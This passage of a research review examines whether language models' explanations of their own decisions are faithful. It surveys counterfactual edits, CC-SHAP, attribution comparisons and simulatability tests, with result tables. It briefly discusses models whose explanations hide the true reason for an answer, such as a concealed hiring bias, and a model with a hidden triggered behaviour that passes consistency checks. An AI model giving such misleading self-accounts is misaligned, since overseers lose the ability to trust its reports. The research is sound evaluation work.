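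Nobody knows the model's real reasons, so the researchers used the word that occlusion ranked highest as a substitute. They wrote the explanation in three forms: the word itself, the text with that word redacted, and the text with that word replaced by one that suited the second most likely label. They trained each model on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 of its original training examples so that it would keep its other abilities.

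The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed before and after training. In this version of the check, an explanation passes if the label changes at all, and each explanation may name or change only one word.

| Model | Explanation | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Word | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
| 7B | Redaction | 10.2 → 27.1 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 23.7 → 32.3 |
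| 7B | Edit | 17.3 → 24.1 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| 13B | Word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| 13B | Redaction | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| 13B | Edit | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

The pass rate rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on correct labels instead of explanations usually lowered the pass rate or made little difference to it, so practice on the task itself does not explain the gains.

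The gains for single words are weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because the training target was nearly the same as the test. The models learned to name the word with the largest effect when masked, and the check then masked the word they named. The transfer to other settings is more interesting. After the 13B model learned to name words in tweets, its pass rate rose by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news. It also got better at redactions and edits, which it had not been trained on. Training on redactions or edits did not carry over reliably to new tasks.

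The models also improved when they could list as many words as they liked. On tweets, the pass rate for the 13B model's lists rose from 23.4% to 43.5%. The improvement held at every list length from one to five words, so longer lists did not cause it.

The paper reports that training caused no significant loss of accuracy, but after training on single words, accuracy on news topics fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model. On that task, the 13B model's explanations passed the consistency check more often after training, while the 7B model's passed less often.

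*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a broader kind of agreement. A model describes how it handles a class of requests, for example by stating that it will refuse to endorse discrimination, and separately responds to a request of that class. It is consistent if the description predicts the response. Rewarding agreement alone could make the description more accurate, but it could also change the behaviour to match an inaccurate description.

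### Larger models and guided edits

Scale helps with counterfactual edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* ran the edit version of the check on ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, using film reviews and e-SNLI pairs with two possible labels. The table shows how often the edits changed the model's own answer:

| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
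| Film reviews | Llama 3 (1B to 70B) | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B to 72B) | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 (1B to 70B) | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B to 72B) | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Some of this increase may have little to do with explanation, because a very small model can fail by writing a clumsy edit or by giving almost every text the same label. The increase is also consistent with the weak effect of size that Nguyen and colleagues found, because a model can be able to edit a text to reverse its answer without being able to write down everything the answer depended on.

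The study compared three ways of requesting an edit. The averages over all models and both tasks are:

| Request | Edits that changed the answer | Changes that fell within the human rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text, in a new session | 61.8% | 40.1% |
| Edit the text, in the conversation with the original answer | 65.4% | 42.7% |
| List the words that caused the label, then change only those | 62.9% | 46.5% |

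The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that listing words first makes the edits less faithful. On average, listing words first did worse than asking in the original conversation but slightly better than the plain request, which it beat in 11 of 20 comparisons. It most clearly hurt the Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, lowering the pass rate by 1 to 11 points in all six comparisons. It is safer to conclude that guidance moved the edits towards the words people had marked without making the edits much more likely to change the answer.

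### What a pass proves

A text with every word redacted would pass the redaction check, since no model could classify it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this but did not see it happen. However, when they asked Llama 2-70B to make a hostile review of a film about Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible, it wrote an entirely new review that called the film a "must-see". The new review counted as a faithful explanation because the model classified it as positive, even though it doesn't show which words had made the original negative.

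In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues measured how common such excessive edits are. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, classification tasks with only two to four features. One task was to decide from a house's floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether it cost more than $1.5 million. They collected each model's answers for all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each answer.

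They defined an edit's excess distance as its distance from the original minus the distance of the smallest edit that changes the answer. Distance is the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range. Suppose a house is halfway along the range on all four features, and the smallest edit that changes the answer raises its floor area by 20% of the range. That edit has a distance of 0.20 / 4 = 0.05. Setting all four features to their maximum has a distance of 0.50, so its excess distance is 0.45.

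o3's edits always changed its answer, but their average excess on house prices was 0.42. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, which passes the check but explains only that bigger houses cost more.

When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. On a task about income, the average pass rate fell from 97% under the open request to 36% under this strict one. Across all models and tasks, the edit was exactly the smallest one that worked in 2.9% of cases under the open request and 14.9% under the strict one. The models edited in the right direction but usually by the wrong amount, which a check that counts only changed answers cannot detect.

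A limit on length or distance, as in the one-word explanations of Doi and colleagues, removes these easy passes but not those a model gets by predicting what people would say. Madsen's group found that Llama 2-70B did about equally well whether they asked what it would answer or what a human would. The model's use of general knowledge about sentiment in both cases could explain this, but so could self-knowledge if the model classifies as people do. Madsen and colleagues accept such explanations as faithful because they match the model's behaviour. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations (2023)* argues that tests of this kind measure only consistency.

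The difference matters most when a model has a reason that people would not expect. Madsen's group mention Amazon's hiring system, which counted membership of a women's chess club against applicants. Suppose that a language model with the same bias rejects a biologist, but would accept her if either her degree or the word "women's" were different. The model suggests changing the degree to computer science, this reverses the decision, and the explanation passes the check. The explanation does not mention the bias, and the recruiter has a test result that seems to rule it out.

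Researchers can find such omissions only by testing the features that the model did not name. Pawar and colleagues did this by changing single details about a client, and also by testing whether a single detail was enough to preserve the model's choice of advisor. In the second test, they kept one detail, marked the other 17 as unknown and recorded how often the model still chose the same advisor. In 58.1% of recommendations, some unnamed detail preserved the choice more often than the weakest of the three named ones. For GPT-5.4, this share fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning effort, so newer models that think for longer may leave out less.

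When the models rated the risk of prompts, the share was only 8.9%, but each prompt contained three or four risks, leaving at most one to omit. The models cited attempts to bypass safety rules most often, even though harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more.

### What a failure proves

A check can fail because the explanation is wrong, or because the other words in the text are enough to support the model's answer. On tweets, the word that Doi and colleagues chose by occlusion changed the 7B model's label only 34.2% of the time. With two labels, no other single word could have done better, so every one-word explanation would have failed for the remaining two thirds.

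The model may also have misunderstood the request. Doi and colleagues excluded explanations that broke the format, such as lists containing words that were not in the text, and counted them as failures to follow instructions. Pawar and colleagues found that the details models named were much more stable when they had to choose from fixed names than when they used their own words. For the choice of advisor, the instability score was 0.93 with free-form answers and 0.24 with fixed names. A check on the free-form answers would have tested explanations that might change on the next run.

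Random variation is another possibility, and Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that both answers and explanations vary between runs. Madsen's group took one response per prompt, though at a setting that keeps responses nearly constant. They recognise that a failure shows only that a model did not explain itself faithfully under the prompts they tried. But they consider it a serious problem if even one natural wording produces unfaithful explanations, because ordinary users don't try six wordings and compare the results.

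Researchers can rule out some of these causes. Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 20 versions of each request for an edit, and none led Llama 3.3 70B to produce edits that were both effective and small. They also reworded the income task 50 times to test whether the model's answers were unstable. The answers were stable except near the boundary between the two labels, and 91.4% of the failed edits failed under all 50 wordings, so the fault in this case lay with the explanations.

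### The wrong answers

Madsen's group discarded every text that a model had classified incorrectly. They asked the model to edit each text so that its label became the opposite of the correct one. If the model had already called a positive review negative, it could return the review unchanged when asked to make it negative, and still pass. The 2026 study of counterfactual edits avoids this problem by requesting the opposite of the model's own answer, so it doesn't need to exclude misclassified texts for this reason.

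Discarding the texts that a model gets wrong makes models hard to compare, because each model is tested only on the texts it got right. It also removes the best evidence on whether models explain their own decisions or predict what people would say, since the two are more likely to differ when the model is wrong.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* includes such a case among its example prompts. The model must say whether "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. It wrongly answers yes. To reverse the answer, it changes "animal" to "cat", and in a new session it answers no. The edit suggests that the model had assumed the animal was a dog, and knowing this would help a developer correct the error. The rule that Madsen's group used would have excluded this case.

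## Consistency checks that compare what drives the answer with what drives the explanation

Another kind of consistency check scores how much each input word contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the text of the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. If "ten" led a model to label the soccer pair a contradiction but had no influence on the explanation, the explanation has probably missed the reason.

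In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) proposed such checks, arguing that the words that matter for a label should also matter for its explanation, and that noise in the input should disturb both to a similar degree. The T5-based models they tested passed. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, suspect that the models passed because the thresholds were loose. They replaced the thresholds with a continuous score, CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values.

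### How CC-SHAP works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the Shapley value φⱼ of every input token *j* for the probability of the answer.
2. Divide each value by the total size of all of them, *r*ⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|. This puts the answer and the explanation on the same scale and keeps minus signs.
3. Do the same for each of the *T* tokens in the explanation, then average the results: *c*ⱼ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *r*ⱼᵗ.
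4. Take the cosine similarity of the answer's contributions **a** and the explanation's contributions **c**, which is **a** · **c** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**c**‖). It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that only three words of the soccer pair matter, and that the model answers "contradiction" and explains, "Numbers differ." With invented Shapley values:

| Output token | ten | Five | soccer | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
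| contradiction | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.07 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Numbers | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| differ | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |

The average for the two words of the explanation is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and its cosine similarity with the answer's contributions is 0.43 / (0.678 × 0.648) = 0.98.

If the model had written an explanation about soccer, with contributions of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the similarity would still be 0.38, even though the three words would be in reverse order of importance. The cosine can't fall below zero when every contribution is positive, so a moderate score is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem.

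Step 3 gives every token of the explanation equal weight, so "the" counts as much as "ten". Dividing by the total in step 2 can also hide how little the explanation depends on the original input. When the model explains an answer it has already given, its prompt also contains that answer and the request to explain it, but CC-SHAP compares only the contributions of the original input. An explanation might depend almost entirely on the word "contradiction" and only slightly on the two sentences, and the division would scale that slight influence up to full size. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for explanation tokens that the input barely affects, and report that these were very rare.

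They estimate the Shapley values from only 2*p* + 1 subsets of *p* tokens, so 20 tokens need 41 subsets. Even so, one example takes about four minutes.

### Eight measures on the same models

Earlier tests had used different models and data, so nobody could tell whether their results agreed. Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven of these tests alongside CC-SHAP on 11 open models: GPT-2, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). They used 100 examples from each of five tasks, including e-SNLI and ComVE.

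The table gives some of the e-SNLI results. For the first six tests, the figures are the percentage of explanations that passed.

| Test | An explanation passes if | Llama-2-7B base | Llama-2-7B chat | Mistral-7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | It mentions any inserted word that changes the answer | 65 | 52 | 60 | 58 |
| Biasing features | It mentions any suggested answer that sways the model | 1 | 38 | 47 | 100 |
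| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 53 | 27 | 32 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 57 | 27 | 38 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | A mistake in the reasoning changes the answer | 58 | 18 | 26 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged | 47 | 71 | 59 | 100 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | (no pass mark) | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
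| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | (no pass mark) | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The pass rates for the base version of Llama-2-7B range from 1% to 65%. Its explanations score as more faithful than the chat version's on four of the six tests, but less faithful on the other two and on CC-SHAP.

A test's rules can largely determine its result. For example, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, rarely changes its answer when someone alters its reasoning or suggests an answer. It therefore passes tests that require the answer to stay the same and fails tests that require it to change, regardless of what its explanations contain.

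Parcalabescu and Frank correlated CC-SHAP with the other tests, example by example. CC-SHAP agreed best with the counterfactual-edit test, but their correlation reached 0.2 in only 9 of the 55 combinations of model and task, and fell to −0.2 or below in two. With 100 examples per combination, unrelated tests would produce about three correlations that far from zero in either direction, so the agreement is probably real but weak. The test that adds mistakes had the second most positive correlations and the most negative ones.

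For explanations written after the answer, the average CC-SHAP score lay between −0.27 and 0.26 in every combination. By this estimate, the words that drove the models' answers had little in common with the words that drove their explanations. Chat versions scored higher than base versions in 22 of 25 comparisons, and all three exceptions involved Falcon-40B. Scores showed no clear trend with model size. However, many of the answers were close to guesses. On e-SNLI, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, only Mistral's chat version got more than half right.

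CC-SHAP's results also varied less than those of the other tests when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated them three times on ComVE with seven models. They count this as an advantage and explain that the input contributions were almost equal even when the model wrote a different explanation. But a measure that barely changes between explanations may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

### Cosine or rank correlation

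Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, found this weakness in a much larger study. Their Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank contains over 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations, about five per answer, from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. To keep the computation manageable, they replaced Shapley values with LIME and a form of integrated gradients, and scored each explanation as a whole instead of token by token.

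They compared cosine similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the *m* scored tokens:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ⱼ² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Here *d*ⱼ is the difference between token *j*'s rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. In the soccer example, ρ is 1 for "Numbers differ" and −1, the lowest possible score, for the explanation about soccer, which reverses the answer's ranking. Cosine scored that reversal at 0.38.

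With LIME and the 8B model on ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.077 for the worst of five explanations and 0.087 for the best. The corresponding rank correlations were 0.05 and 0.32. Admoni and colleagues conclude that rank correlation is the more reliable signal because it separates explanations better. In one of their examples, the 3B model chose "windy" in a question about sails. The explanation with the higher rank correlation (0.25) said that wind fills sails, and the one with the lower (0.08) focused on calm seas.

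A wide spread is not enough to make a measure reliable, because random scores are spread out too. If five explanations ranked 60 words at random, the best and worst would differ by about 0.30 on average, slightly more than the 0.27 that Admoni's group found. Rank correlation is also sensitive to words that hardly matter. If the answer's contributions are (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and the explanation's are (0.90, 0.04, 0.06), the cosine similarity is almost exactly 1, but ρ is only 0.5 because two minor words have changed places. LIME estimates its scores from random samples, so it can easily reorder such words. With integrated gradients, which involves no sampling, the gap between the best and worst explanation was only 0.15.

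Explanations of wrong answers were about as consistent as explanations of right ones on every measure, with average differences of at most 0.011. Teofili and colleagues did find a gap between Claude's explanations of right and wrong answers in entity resolution, but the models, tasks and measure all differed between the two studies.

### Training on attribution scores

Admoni and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from the spread in rank correlation, which would be impossible if the spread were only noise. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely and the other less likely. For each question, they paired the explanations with the highest and lowest rank correlation. Their models learned to write free text, unlike those of Doi and colleagues, which had also been trained using an attribution method but learned to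 name a word.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B on new ECQA questions, scored with LIME, were:

| Training | Who answers | Worst of five | Average | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.313 |
| Preference pairs | Original model | 0.072 | 0.202 | 0.329 |
| Preference pairs | Trained model | 0.079 | 0.206 | 0.335 |
| Best explanations only | Trained model | −0.035 | 0.107 | 0.245 |

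Preference training raised average consistency by about 0.02, several times the margin of error, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. So the preference pairs contained some information. Models trained on one set of questions also improved on others. Training models to imitate only the best explanations made consistency much worse.

The gains look larger in the paper because it reports them as percentages of scores that start near zero. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the worst score rose from −0.019 to 0.018, which the paper describes as nearly doubling, a gain of 92.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the worst score rose by 0.0004 and the median fell by 0.009. This is closer to no effect, though Admoni and colleagues read it as the same pattern on a smaller scale.

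The second row of the results matters most for explaining an existing model, because it shows how well the trained copy explained the original model's answers. For the 8B model, most of the gain remained in this setting. For the 3B model on ECQA, the average rose by only 0.001, compared with 0.022 when the trained model also gave the answers. Most of the smaller model's improvement therefore came from changes in how it answered.

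Training also improved only the kind of consistency that Admoni's group had trained on. Models trained with integrated gradients scored within 0.005 of their earlier scores when measured with LIME. The two methods agreed on which explanations were best about as often as random choice would. Across 10,880 questions, they picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%, both of which are the figures expected by chance. Admoni's group describes this as moderate agreement.

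Admoni and colleagues reply that training can't have exploited quirks of one attribution method, because cosine similarity, which they had not trained on, also improved. This is not convincing, since both measures use the same LIME scores and would share any error in them. Three annotators could not see the difference either, rating the explanations' plausibility at 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after.

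*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trains models using the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues instead of attribution scores. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for mentioning an inserted factor if and only if that factor changed the answer. This reward depends on what the explanation claims, whereas attribution scores depend only on which words helped to produce it. However, the reward covers only factors that someone thought to insert.

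### Is consistency necessary for faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the tests they compared it with measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since an answer and an explanation may be consistent even if different parts of the network produced them. For example, a model with a hidden behaviour could give consistent answers and explanations until someone finds the input that triggers the behaviour, so passing a test is only provisional. They compare such tests to police questioning and hope for something closer to a lie detector, which would read internal signals that a model can't easily suppress.

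A simpler limitation of CC-SHAP is that it measures which words influenced an explanation but not the explanation's content. Suppose a model labels the soccer pair a contradiction because of "ten" and then gives the explanation, "The number ten made no difference." The model relies on "ten" to write this sentence, so the false explanation could score close to 1.

The same gap is a reason to doubt that an accurate explanation needs a high score. "The word soccer made no difference" may be true, but the model has to draw on "soccer" to write it, which lowers the score. An explanation also needs some words just to be readable. "There cannot be both five and ten children" takes "children" from the input, even if the model would have given the same answer about ten dogs. A model that had learned a fact about itself, such as that it always compares numbers first, could state it without using any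 word from the pair.

A weaker condition does seem necessary. If an explanation correctly names "ten" as a reason, then "ten" must have influenced the explanation's text, since the model would otherwise have to guess the number. But CC-SHAP rewards "ten" having the same share of influence on the explanation as on the answer, and an explanation can be correct without that match.

Even with a better condition, this approach could not settle whether attributions or self-explanations are more faithful, because it treats the attribution of the answer as the truth and measures the self-explanation against it. An attribution compared with itself would always score 1. A self-explanation may score badly because it is unfaithful or because the attribution is. The disagreement between LIME and integrated gradients makes an unfaithful attribution a serious possibility.

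### Testing the measures on edited models

To test whether a measure can recognise a faithful explanation, a researcher needs cases where the reason for an answer is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such cases by editing a model so that one version treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. Both versions answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

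A measure's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order:

| Measure | Fact checks | Counting objects | Questions with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
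| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |

CC-SHAP was rarely much better than guessing. Replacing the reasoning with dots, a test that takes far less compute, did best overall and was the only one to beat chance on every task with both models. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that CC-SHAP does poorly because it runs the model on texts with missing words, which are unlike the model's normal input. They also found that measuring how far the answer's probability moves usually worked better than only checking whether the answer changes.

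CC-SHAP did reach 0.90 and 0.94 with Gemma on a fourth task, completing analogies such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to…", but those results are unreliable because the edits often failed. The researchers checked each edit by testing whether the faithful explanation was less surprising to the model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was for fact checks, but less than half the time for analogies. The models' knowledge of the real capitals may have been too strong for the edits to override.

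The ranking of the measures also depends on how the edits are made. In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava put the new fact in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. They also wrote the explanations themselves so that each one stated the edited fact. A measure could therefore score well by detecting which explanation agrees with the prompt, which is easier than detecting how the model reached its answer. When they edited the weights instead, most results did not differ significantly, but those for fact checking did. On that task, the filler-tokens measure's score for Qwen fell from 0.82 to 0.46 in the February 2025 version of the paper, though that version also reports that weight edits can be sensitive to their settings.

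That version was harsher, concluding that all the measures often fail to beat chance. It counted ties as failures, which penalised measures that can only pass or fail an explanation. Ties can't explain every change, however. For Gemma on fact checks, filler tokens scored 0.28 in February and 0.89 in the published paper. According to the later version, results depend heavily on whether a rise in the answer's probability after the reasoning is removed counts the same as a fall. Researchers have to settle such details before using one of these measures to compare explanations, and the choice can reverse the result.

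Two other projects look further inside the model, as Parcalabescu and Frank had recommended. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activations with those from another run and so avoids feeding the model unnatural text. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to forget a single step of its written reasoning. If the answer then changes, the model's weights held information that the step described and the answer depended on. Models that had forgotten a step also wrote new reasoning in support of different answers, which suggests that the training had removed more than the step's wording.

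## Which explanation better predicts what the model does next

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict the model's answers to other inputs. Researchers need only the model's answers to measure it, whereas comparing what drives an answer with what drives its explanation requires a trustworthy attribution.

### The two-step test

The test usually has two steps:

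1. The observer sees an input, the model's answer and a related input, and predicts the model's answer to the related input.
2. The observer sees the same material plus the model's explanation of its first answer, and predicts again.

The gain is the observer's accuracy in step 2 minus its accuracy in step 1.

Suppose a model labels the soccer pair a contradiction, and the related input changes "ten" to "three". A group of five children includes three, so an observer who knows only the first answer will probably predict entailment. If the model explains, "The sentences give different numbers of children", the observer should predict contradiction. An attribution put into words, such as "The most important words are Five and ten", shows that the numbers matter but not how the model compares them, so the observer may still predict entailment. Only the free-text explanation has helped if the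 model then answers contradiction, but it has misled the observer if the model answers entailment.

Attributions and free-text explanations can be compared on one scale by how well they predict what the model does next, because this test only requires an explanation to be readable. Here, "decision process" means a rule that governs the model's behaviour across inputs, not the computation inside the network.

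### Attributions and self-explanations on one scale

In June 2026, Hong and Roth used this test to compare the two kinds of explanation directly. They formed 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The two questions in each pair were about the same passage. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered both questions, and GPT-5-mini, the observer, predicted each model's second answer.

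The attributions were MExGen scores for the sentences of the passage and for the words of the top sentence, put into fixed templates. The table shows the gain in exact matches between prediction and answer, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
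| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Reasoning written before the answer best helped the observer predict what the model would do next, followed by quoted sentences. Explanations written after the answer helped a little, and single words hardly at all. Adding the top word to the quoted sentence lowered the gain for every model, even though it removed no information, so the score depends partly on how the observer reacts to the wording.

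A more serious problem is that GPT-5-mini's prompt left out the passage. It contained only the two questions, the model's first answer and, in the second step, the explanation. In one example, GPT-5-mini had to predict how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it predicted 1890. The model's reasoning on the first question included the fact that the passage describes only an Office of Western Medicine. With that reasoning in the prompt, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning helped by supplying information that anyone who had read the passage could have given.

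Quoted sentences have the same advantage. For Llama, quoting a random sentence from the passage gave a gain of 4.5 points. Quoting the sentence that the attribution ranked highest added another 12.4, which Hong and Roth take as evidence that the attribution carries information about the model. But the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 imitate answerable ones, so two questions about a passage may well concern the same sentence. A sentence that matters for the first answer could then help predict the second for reasons unrelated to the model.

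A second experiment supports this suspicion. Hong and Roth trained a small student model to copy each larger model's answers, with or without explanations as extra training text. The student could read the passage. Adding attributions changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, while adding Llama's reasoning raised it by 15.3 points and adding Mistral's raised it by 3.3. Training a student is a different test from informing an observer, but attributions lost their advantage when the passage was available.

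Hong and Roth also checked how much of the benefit of reasoning was specific to the model that wrote it. They gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers:

| Whose answers | Own reasoning | Llama's | Mistral's | Qwen's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | – | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 16.3 | – | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 20.1 | 21.8 | – |

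A model's own reasoning was the best predictor of its answers in all three cases, but by a small margin. The average gain was 21.5 points with the model's own reasoning and 19.6 with another model's. So about nine tenths of the gain came from information about the passage and the questions, and at most two points came from anything specific to the model.

### Self-explanations from 18 models

In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and gave the observers the full inputs. They wanted a test that would stay useful longer than hint-based experiments, since recent Claude models had begun to ignore the hints.

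The 18 models were given short descriptions of people and made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave a company. A seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For six of the datasets, the related input was another record that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids impossible combinations, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. There were 7,000 pairs, and five language models served as observers.

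When an observer already predicts well, an explanation has little room to help. Mayne and colleagues therefore divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the observers' average accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. The normalized gain is (0.8144 − 0.7118) / (1 − 0.7118) = 0.356, so the explanations removed about 36% of the observers' errors. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The smallest models had the lowest gains, but among the proprietary models, larger ones had no higher gains than smaller ones.

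An observer cannot reach a gain of 100% if a model answers the same question differently on different runs. Even an observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

The normalized gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made the observers' predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

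Reasoning helped observers less here than in Hong and Roth's experiment. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation addressed to the user helped observers more than the reasoning that preceded it. The relevant points may have been harder to find in the reasoning, which averaged 722 words, against 135 for the explanation. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the reasoning was only 31 to 36 words long and included facts from a passage the observer could not see.

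### Explanations written by another model

When the model gave the same answer to both inputs, the observers often wrongly predicted a change. They did so in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Almost any explanation might reduce this bias simply by making the first answer look well founded.

To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family, and the normalized gains were:

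| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain. This is close to the share that carried over between models in Hong and Roth's experiment, even though the tasks, models and observers differed. Most of what an observer learns from a self-explanation seems to be a sensible argument for the answer, which another capable model could also supply.

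The remaining difference was small but appeared in every family. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the short time at the company, while Claude cited several factors, including low salary and an entry-level job. The two models gave different answers for the related record, which had a longer time at the company and more education. All five observers predicted correctly from the model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

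Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, which would fit the earlier finding that models can predict some of their own outputs better than other models can. In a summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues also offer a simpler possibility, that models learn facts about themselves during training. For example, GPT-5.2 might generally stress time at the company and mention this in its explanations without any access to how it reached a particular answer.

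The experiment doesn't support the paper's broad conclusion that external explanation methods cannot replicate this advantage. The outside explainers were language models that had no access to the model they were explaining. Mayne and colleagues did not test attribution methods, which rerun the model or read its internal values. The records had only 8 to 13 features, so occlusion would have needed about a dozen extra runs to find which features the answer depended on. Telling the observers the result might have helped them more than a paragraph of prose.

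### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one such case, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not take active measures, then swerved when the sexes were swapped.

These rates include pairs that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation, because the definition doesn't require them to have been right before they read it. Some failures may also occur because the model's answers vary between runs. The rates therefore don't exactly measure how often explanations caused a mistake.

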